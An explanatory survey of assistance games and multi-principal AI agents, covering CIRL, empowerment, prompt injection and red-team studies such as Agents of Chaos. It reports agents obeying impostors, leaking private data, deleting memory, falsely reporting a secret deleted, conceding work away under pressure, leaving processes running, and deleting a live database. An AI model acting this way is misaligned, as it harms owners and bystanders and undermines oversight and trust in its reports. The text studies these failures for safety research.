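Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, which is worth 1. But a robot that assumes she is making what she prefers will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

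Her behaviour now depends on how the robot will interpret it, so the robot's old model of her is wrong. One of each used to mean that θ was exactly 0.5, but now it is consistent with a range of values. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers can't simply treat her as part of the environment, because the environment would then change whenever the robot changed its plan.

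The full game still reduces to a POMDP, but a much larger one. An imaginary coordinator chooses both the robot's action and a rule specifying what the human would do for every possible θ. With four human actions and ten possible goals, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or just over a million. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through them by calculating the human's best action directly for any plan the robot might follow, which they can do because she knows everything relevant. This leaves only the robot's actions to search. The method also works if the human is noisily rational.

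Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot infer a reward function from a simulated human's path across a grid, for 500 randomly drawn functions. The robot did significantly better when she chose her path partly to teach it the function than when she went straight to the best spot (p < 0.0001). They also varied how rational she was in the robot's model of her, and the robot did best with a setting between random and perfectly rational. It did badly when she was perfectly rational in the model, because many different goals have the same best path.

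### Literal and pragmatic robots

A human is pedagogic if she chooses actions partly to show the robot her goal, and a robot is pragmatic if it interprets her actions with that in mind. A literal human just pursues her goal, and a literal robot assumes that this is all she is doing. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) brought the ideas of pedagogy and pragmatics into assistance games from cognitive science. It compares the pragmatic robot to a listener who works out what a speaker meant.

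In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which assumption is safer when a robot can't tell whether a person is acting literally or trying to teach it. In their example, the robot has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50 per cent and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. If the person was only walking to work, the pragmatic robot has ruled out walking on the grass without good evidence.

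Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can do no better with that human. A human switches from literal to pedagogic behaviour because it helps, so the literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one.

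Milli and Dragan then used paths that 60 people had drawn through a grid, some of them while trying to teach another person. The literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, but giving the robot an estimate of each person's style made no difference. They also show that a model that predicts people's behavior better can still lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

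Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue for the pragmatic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026). ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. The short shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

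Suppose the robot begins with a 20 per cent belief that she wants the short shape, which she does. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done that half the time, so a literal robot raises its belief only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely by its estimate, so it puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. She can't get the short shape in that round whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help. This happens whenever the robot's starting belief in the short shape is below one third.

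A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have shown it just as easily by placing her block on top, so it infers the short shape from a block at the side. To do this, it simulates a literal human, then a slightly random literal robot learning from her, and then a pedagogic human planning around that robot. The robot's belief in the short shape approaches 1 as it assumes a higher β for the person, but she must be fairly rational for this inference to work. With the simulated robot's own β set to 1, the belief rises to 0.71 if her β is 5. If her β is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31 and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

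Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Checking these conditions and finding the solution takes no longer than planning with a known goal. Many games don't meet the conditions. In the paperclip game, for instance, signalling reduces the reward by 0.02.

Their example also shows why the two papers reach different conclusions. These are the chances that a perfectly rational person gets the shape she wants, if one person in five wants the short one:

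| | She signals | She just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic robot fails literal people who want the tall shape and start at the side, while the literal robot fails everyone who wants the short shape. Milli and Dragan are concerned about the 60 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to place her block on top next time, but nothing she learns would help with the literal robot. This favours the pragmatic robot for regular users and the literal one for strangers.

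### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an AI assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

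They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because most of its early attempts at building were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the human will do next and what the finished house will look like, giving a probability for each type of block at each position. The search uses these predictions to estimate the rewards and consequences of the assistant's actions.

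The table shows how each assistant did with the same simulated human, on houses it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The best version of PPO improved partly because it earned points only for the blocks it placed itself, which meant it no longer shared the human's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

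They also compared eight models of the human, and here the noisily rational approach matched real people poorly. A model trained to maximise reward with some randomness finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but fell behind over time, because small errors added up. The best models combined imitation with planning. One finished 26 per cent in three minutes and 91 per cent in twenty, against 25 and 95 per cent for real people.

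An assistant trained with that model reduced the number of actions the simulated human took from 245 to 179. Two alternatives, modelled on code-completion tools and on the first stage of chatbot training, saved only about five actions each. In a study with real players, people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the chatbot-style assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other wrong ones.

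This is strong evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before, but weaker evidence that they beat other training methods. The chatbot-style assistant learned to help from only nine recorded sessions, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in a game. The goal was also unusually clear, since each house had an exact plan and each block was either right or wrong.

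### Learning to work together over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best strategy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues provide such a guarantee for a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the human learns her current θ and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward. The researchers measure performance by assistance regret, which is how far the human and assistant fall short of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

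The difficulty is the number of pairs. With ten possible goals, four human actions and five assistant actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴, or about 655 million. The new algorithms avoid checking them one by one and reach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall roughly proportional to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, that is a tenth of a point per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code linking the human's actions to the assistant's policies, the shortfall is proportional to √T, or a hundredth of a point per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent in every such game, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same.

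The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. She has to work out a good joint plan, play her part in it and rarely change it, so that the assistant can catch up. No nurse will do the calculation, although keeping to a routine is sensible advice for anyone training an assistant. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, and a robot often can't tell how useful it was. Her goals may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning runs into fundamental limits if they do. (A later section covers machines that change what people want.)

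### Three objections

Milli and Dragan warn that designers who give up specifying the objective may have to specify the human instead, which could be just as hard. The Minecraft results support this warning, since the standard formula modeled real players poorly even in a game with an exact score. They also offer a partial solution, because a few hours of recordings, combined with planning, produced a model good enough to help real people.

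An assistant can also infer a person's biases along with her goal, and advise her instead of acting for her. In simulations, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) found that an assistant that accounted for the user's biases did better than one that didn't. Its advising assistant also outperformed systems that first learned a reward function and then took over the task. Advising is safer when the assistant's model is wrong, because the user can ignore the advice.

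The game's definition also assumes that the human knows θ. A nurse trying two new brands of dressing may not yet know which she prefers, so her choices reflect her experience so far as well as what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The robot sees which option the person chooses, but not how much they liked it.

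Surprisingly, someone who learns better alone doesn't always make a better partner for the robot, because it also matters how much her choices communicate. Suppose one nurse keeps using a brand after a good result and switches after a bad one. She learns slowly, but the robot can infer from each choice how the last one went. A colleague who averages all her results makes better choices by herself, but a single choice reveals less about the latest result. A later review of the work, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, notes that the robot's task would be easy if the person already knew her preferences, because it could do whatever she suggested most often. The experiments used simple simulated learners in a world where choices had no lasting effects, so they provide stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution.

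The most serious objection concerns how developers build advanced AI. Rohin Shah, whose 2020 work put assistance in terms of POMDPs, thinks the framework is very good but doubts that it carries over to systems produced by large-scale deep learning. In an assistance game, the designer specifies an agent that tracks its uncertainty about θ, whereas deep learning searches for a program that scores well, and that program carries out the reasoning. A program that scores well in an assistance game may not be uncertain about what people want, or defer to them in a new situation.

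Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train language models this way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description that only the human's side can see. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user.

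This would improve what training rewards, but it doesn't fully answer Shah. The last row of the Minecraft table is more relevant, because there the trained network helped just as well without any explicit search. A learned program alone can therefore produce assistance-like behaviour. But the network's training included predicting the goal directly, and every test used houses of a familiar kind. Nobody has shown that a large language model trained like this would stay uncertain about people's goals outside the situations it was trained on.

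### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers leave θ out altogether. Empowerment is a measure of how much control a person has over what happens next, defined as the most information that her actions can carry about the state they lead to:

E(s) = max over p(a_H) of I(a_H; s′)

If a person's actions always work as intended, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A nurse at a junction who can enter any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If a delivery robot parks across one door, she can enter only three rooms and has 1.58 bits. A robot that values her empowerment will move out of the way even if it has no information about where she is going.

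*AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", describes an assistant of this kind. It knows neither her goal nor her policy, so the effects of her actions go into the transition probabilities, just as in a hazard model. Her empowerment then becomes part of the reward:

R = R_original + c · E(s_H)

Here s_H is her part of the state, R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight given to her empowerment. This is a hard case for the distinction between hazards and agents, because the robot acts to help her even though her goals appear in neither its predictions nor its reward.

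The approach showed promise in a grid world and a simulated moon landing, and it did well in a user study. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, wrote that in the moon landing it improved on methods that infer the user's goal. But the meta-review lists clear limitations, including very simple test environments and favourable assumptions about noise.

Exact empowerment is too hard to compute outside small problems, so *AvE* uses a proxy based on the variance of the possible outcomes. This proxy can be misleading. Two rooms at positions −10 and 10 along a corridor have a variance of 100, while four rooms at −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a variance of 5. The proxy therefore scores the two distant rooms higher, although the four nearby ones offer twice as many choices.

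Maximising a person's options would sometimes go wrong even if the robot could count them perfectly. A nurse who locks the drug cupboard gives up an option on purpose, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would favour keeping the cupboard unlocked. It would also favour giving her access to five empty storerooms over the one room where her patient is. The measure doesn't specify whose options matter either, so the robot could make room for her by blocking a visitor's path, or clear the way for a thief.

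*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) addresses some of this by counting only the control she has through her usual actions. If she never enters the storerooms, access to them counts for little. The method also needs no explicit model of the environment, so it can use large neural networks. But it relies more on her behaviour to indicate what is useful to her, so it again depends partly on her goals, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

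The block-building game shows that the two approaches can also agree. With the literal robot, both of the person's moves lead to the tall shape, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. With the pragmatic robot, each move leads to a different shape, so she has 1 bit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call their robot "maximally empowering", and it gives her that control by working out what she wants.

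## AI agents: users, owners and strangers

In an assistance game, the machine has to work out what a person wants, but not which person to help. AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email, files and web browsers, often have to work out both. Within an hour, an agent may receive input from its owner, the owner's colleagues, several companies and strangers, nearly all of it as text.

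### One sentence, three senders

Suppose the hospital gives a ward manager an agent that reads her email and can edit the staff rota. The agent finds "Move Sam's night shift to Friday" in three places: a message from the manager, an email from a nurse, and the bottom of an attachment from an unknown sender. The manager's message is an instruction, so the agent should carry it out. The nurse is a bystander with an interest in the rota but no authority to change it, so the agent should pass her request on to the manager. The attachment is untrusted content, so the agent should leave the rota alone and perhaps warn the manager.

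A language model receives messages, attachments and any search results as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes instructions and data fundamentally indistinguishable to the model. In practice models often tell them apart, and agents in the study rejected many fake commands, but the format doesn't guarantee this. Developers mark which text comes from the user, but *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training format has only one label for users. When several people share an assistant, developers typically write their names into the text under that label.

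### Who outranks whom

AI companies publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. According to *Understanding Principals*, an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter, Anthropic has the highest authority. In the hospital, the firm that built the rota agent would be the operator and the ward manager the user.

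OpenAI's ranking is similar. The company published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model follows the higher-level one. A user can generally override a low-level default against abuse by asking the model to roast her, but no user can override the ban on helping to make a bomb.

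Both companies also address people who are not principals. Anthropic counts other AI agents, documents and search results as non-principals, and wants Claude to treat their instructions as information. It still expects Claude to consider the people involved, for example by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests. One of OpenAI's five values is now "care", which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. The general principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) were users' freedom, minimising harm and sensible defaults. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

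Under either set of rules, the agent should show some consideration for the nurse who emails about Sam's shift, but it doesn't have to obey the nurse. The rules describe how the companies want their agents to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always behave that way.

### Treating a stranger's words as data

The first Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the model to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information. This rule treats whoever wrote the text as a hazard. The writer's wishes give the agent no reason to act on them, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether the writer is honest.

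Suppose that out of every 100 outside emails containing an instruction, 99 are honest and one is an attack. Following an honest instruction is worth 1 to the manager, and following an attack is worth −500. An agent that obeys every email loses her about 4 per email on average. A filter that judges the sender's intentions helps as long as attackers don't learn to imitate the emails it passes. If it passes 95 per cent of the honest emails and 2 per cent of the attacks, obeying whatever passes gains her about 0.84 per email. If attacks come to pass as often as honest emails, she loses about 3.8 per email. An agent that never obeys outside text gets 0 in both cases, so its safety doesn't depend on judging the sender's intentions.

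Under this rule, the agent also loses help that honest strangers could give. Suppose the agent orders a drug and the pharmacist emails back, "Stop, this is the wrong drug." If the agent treated the email as noise, it would make the same mistake as a robot arm that treats a deliberate push as a disturbance. Treating the email as information is better, because the agent can infer that something may be wrong, pause the order and ask the manager. It then models what the pharmacist wants without giving him any authority. The rule is still a problem when the manager is asleep and the pharmacist needs an answer now.

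Users can also undo the rule themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If an attacker has edited the file, the user has unknowingly authorised the attack. The model also has to apply the rule correctly every time, so some researchers enforce it outside the model. Yang and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system that does this for checks on permissions and the flow of information.

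### Six agents and twenty researchers

Agents of Chaos, published in February 2026, describes a test of agents that had wide powers and only a written statement of who owned them. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with its own email account, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run almost any command and edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its settings, and also dealt with "non-owners", who had no such authority. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

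The agents ran commands and moved files for non-owners whose requests did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the contents of nine. Another refused to disclose a Social Security number but later passed on an email that contained it. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files on the impostor's orders. It also sent a false accusation about a named, fictional person to its whole mailing list.

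Some failures occurred without any deception. A non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. Two other requests led to a conversation between agents that lasted at least nine days, and to background processes that nobody had told to stop.

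In the most revealing case, Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer, and Ash kept conceding more until it agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering uninvolved users. It changed course only when its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash. The researcher was right to complain and was owed a correction, but that didn't give them authority over whether Ash should go on working for everyone else.

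The agents also behaved well at times. One rejected every attempt to make it spread hidden commands to other agents, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator messages. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email even when a researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise. The agent that had disclosed the Social Security number refused to alter email records, although it had the technical access. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to a second agent, Mira, and warned Mira, which had complied but said it would stop.

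Doug and Mira appeared to resist an impersonation attempt, but their check was unreliable. Someone emailed the two agents claiming to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor who had taken over his accounts. Both refused to believe it, then checked by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly taken. Whoever controlled that account would have claimed to be the owner. The agents also dismissed the other forms of proof the sender offered, so a real owner in that position could not have regained their trust.

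Shapira and colleagues reported case studies and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt. Most of the worst failures involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't give the same tests to agents running the other model, so this is weak evidence about which model is safer. The software was also at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study does establish that agents with real tools can fail in these ways, because that takes only one example of each failure.

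### What a stakeholder model would contain

Shapira and colleagues conclude that these agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with, who else their actions affect and what they owe each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". The owner was often absent when this happened, as were the people whose emails the agents disclosed.

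Yang and colleagues write down a decision problem that makes part of this idea precise. An agent serving N users chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · U₁(a) + w₂ · U₂(a) + … + w_N · U_N(a), with a restricted to a permitted set F

U_i is how good the action is for user i, and w_i is the weight given to her interests. F contains the actions that the rules allow, given who may overrule whom and who may see what. Their paper covers only users who are principals, but the formula can also represent a bystander as someone with a positive weight and no say in what F contains.

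Suppose the ward manager tells her agent to email all staff a list of who is off sick and why. Sending the list is worth 3 to her and −4 to a nurse whose illness it would reveal. If each has a weight of 1, the total is −1 and the agent should refuse. If the manager's weight is 2 instead, the total is +2 and the agent should send the list. A rule that health details may go only to the personnel department removes this action from F, the set of actions the agent may take, so the agent refuses whatever the weights are. The rule protects the nurse's privacy but doesn't let her order the agent to change the rota.

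Ash treated the researcher's distress as authority, which confuses how much a person's interests count with what the agent is permitted to do. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and ignore a bystander's interests because she can't give it orders.

Shapira and colleagues identify two other gaps. The agents had a poor sense of their own limits, so they made permanent changes in response to passing requests. They also lost track of who could read what. Ash announced in a public channel that it would reply silently by email.

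Better engineering can fix some of this. Checking who sent a message is a job for software more than for the language model. Software can check an account's permanent identifier, which would have exposed the impostor on that chat server, although this gets harder when an agent works across many platforms. It is much harder to write a check that determines what the agent owes a justifiably angry stranger.

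### Several users at once

Most agents will have more trouble with colleagues who disagree than with impostors. In work that first appeared in April 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on three office tasks with several users. In the first, users such as a chief executive and an engineer gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which to follow and then carry them out. In the second, it had to protect confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. In the third, it had to arrange a meeting between people who had revealed different amounts about when they were free.

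The score for choosing instructions, called F1, falls when the model accepts an instruction it should refuse or rejects a valid one. If three instructions are valid and the model accepts those three plus one it should have refused, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 86 per cent. The privacy score measures whether the model kept restricted information from people without permission, and the usefulness score measures whether it still helped people who had permission.

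| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |

The best models were good at recognising who had authority, at least when the prompt stated everyone's role. They had more trouble carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried them out correctly 86 per cent of the time when requests were compatible and 62 per cent when they conflicted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 94.2 and 86.8 per cent.

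GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no private information, but it also failed many people who were entitled to an answer. This is similar to the freezing robot problem, but in an office setting. A model that refuses everybody has perfect privacy, so a privacy score means little without a usefulness score.

Privacy protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a one-question test may still reveal private information to someone who keeps asking. The meeting task was harder when users revealed only part of their availability, and GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2 to 75.0 per cent.

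In these tests the designers fixed the order of authority in advance. Yang and colleagues don't recommend this for real workplaces, because an assistant that always sides with the most senior person could reinforce existing power imbalances. They want authority to come from explicit rules that people can inspect, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### A goal that changes during the conversation

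An agent may lose track of what a user wants even when she is its only user and her authority is not in doubt. In many of the earlier models, a person's goal stays fixed while the machine learns about it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville treat the goal as a hidden state that can change between messages. The agent sees only the conversation, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

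In their model, a user's intent at turn t consists of a task, such as finding a restaurant, and a set of details, such as the city and type of food. It also records which details she has revealed so far. The intent can develop in three ways:

- She reveals a detail ("I'm vegan").
- She revises one (Brooklyn instead of New York).
- She switches tasks, for instance from finding a restaurant to booking it, while some details carry over.

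An agent can interpret the same messages differently depending on whether it expects people to change their minds. Suppose the ward manager mentions a meeting on Thursday in three messages and on Friday in a fourth. The agent initially considers the two days equally likely, and each message names the day she wants with probability 0.95. If the agent assumes her goal is fixed, it gives Friday a probability of 0.3 per cent and treats the last message as a slip. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that she changes her mind between one message and the next, the probability of Friday rises to 69 per cent.

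To test this, Tack and colleagues took problems with known answers and worked backwards. The original problem became the user's final request, and they invented earlier messages in which she wanted something slightly different. The final answer could then be checked automatically. They compared accuracy when the model got the whole problem at once with accuracy after six changes in a conversation:

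| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The drop in maths is the clearest result, because that test had 200 problems at primary-school level. The software test had only 50, so GPT 5.5's drop there was three problems. GPT 5.1's zero is also less informative than it looks, because the model tended to use up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching files.

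Models had the most trouble when the user switched tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy in maths fell to 87.5 per cent after two switches, while it was 96 or 97 per cent after two revelations or two revisions. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96 per cent of the time after revelations and revisions, but only 82 per cent after two switches.

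On database queries with task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65 per cent. It scored 75 when each turn included a correct summary of everything the user had asked for so far, and 80 when it was given the whole problem at once. The 15-point loss therefore comes partly from misreading the user's intent and partly from acting badly on a correct reading when the conversation is full of outdated requests.

### Asking the right person

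An agent that isn't sure what someone wants can ask. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74 per cent more often than agents that could not interact with the user. That figure is the largest improvement rather than the average, but it shows how much asking can help when instructions leave something out.

Agents sometimes guess when they could easily ask. In Yang and colleagues' meeting task, the older model Llama-3-70B often settled on a time before asking about missing availability, and in one case it declared agreement although a participant had said the time didn't suit. Stronger models gathered the availability they needed and found a valid time in fewer than four turns.

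The agents in Agents of Chaos had almost the reverse habit. They readily asked for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act independently. But asking didn't prevent the worst mistakes, because they sometimes asked the wrong person. Before wiping its mail setup, Ash checked with the non-owner who wanted the secret deleted, not with the owner, who would lose his agent's email. Mira did better when it learned that Doug had refused a request Mira had accepted. It asked their owner which of them was right.

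In the assistance game with the two medical kits, asking a question carried a penalty, but it was clear whom to ask. When several people are involved, the value of an answer also depends on whether the person giving it has authority over the action and bears its consequences. An agent that is properly uncertain and asks before every risky step could still cause harm if it always asks the person who made the request.

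### When the user is a program

Testing agents with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the user with a program. Yang and colleagues had another language model play the users in their privacy and meeting tests, while Tack and colleagues mostly used scripts. The user is then literally part of the environment, because the developer's software determines both how the user replies and how the files respond to commands.

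Scripting what users say makes tests repeatable, but it hides how people react to the agent. In Tack and colleagues' tests, users reveal the next detail on schedule whatever the agent does. A more flexible version rewords each message in response to the agent but keeps the content the same. Asking a question doesn't get the agent information any sooner, so these tests can't measure whether it asks good ones. Training in such an environment wouldn't reward an agent for asking questions.

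A simulated user who answers patiently creates the opposite problem, because interrupting a program may carry no penalty, and the agent would then learn to ask whenever it had any doubt. In the earlier example of the two medical kits, a question carried a penalty of 1, so the robot should ask unless it was more than 95 per cent sure. If interrupting the real ward manager carries a penalty of 3, she would rather the robot guessed once it was more than 85 per cent sure. Crowd robots have a similar weakness when developers train them among simulated pedestrians who always step aside.

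Yang and colleagues acknowledge that success in their meeting task depends on which program plays the users. They also had people rate 60 cases, and the scenarios averaged 4.18 out of 5 for plausibility. This supports the choice of situations, but the simulated users may still behave unlike real ones. Agents of Chaos used real people who kept changing their approach, but unlike their study, it could not repeat the same test on every agent.

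A simulated user has no interests of her own, so an agent that treats her badly can lower its score but can't harm her. Effects on bystanders count only if someone has included them in the score. Training with real users doesn't fully solve the problem, because training on their approval can reward the agent for manipulating them.

### Inferring what people want, or letting them state it

Wang and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe two routes to checking whether an agent's action is what its user intended. On the first, a second language model compares each proposed action with her original request. On the second, she expresses her intent directly, by writing rules, setting limits or approving actions one by one. They examined 21 agent products and counted how many used each mechanism:

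| Mechanism | What it involves | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | User limits which files, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Approval | User accepts or rejects individual actions | 15 |
| Written policies | User writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labels | User marks which sources of data to trust | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A model checks actions against the user's request | 0 |

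The case for machine inference is that it requires nothing from the user and can handle judgements that fixed rules can't. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user uses them. A list of forbidden commands can't settle that, and the user can't foresee every permission a long task will need.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless think direct expression is more fundamental. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves too much open for a second model to judge every action against it. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a more capable model couldn't recover it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. A rule that the agent may read only the project folder avoids these problems. Ordinary software can enforce it whether the request came from the owner,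 an impostor or a web page with planted instructions. In this respect it resembles the factory's separation distance, but it limits the machine's actions without assuming anything about the person's.

They also treat the products' choices as large-scale validation, which is less convincing. A mechanism can be popular because it is easy to build or because it shifts responsibility to the user. No product used trust labels, which are also a form of direct expression. The counts show what companies have found practical, but not which mechanisms prevent the most harm.

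Direct expression also works badly at present, as Wang and colleagues admit. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, so people start to click without reading. Clicking "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly broad permissions. Formal rules are too difficult for most users to write. Rules in ordinary language are easier, but the agent has to interpret them, so an attack that misleads the agent can also defeat the rules.

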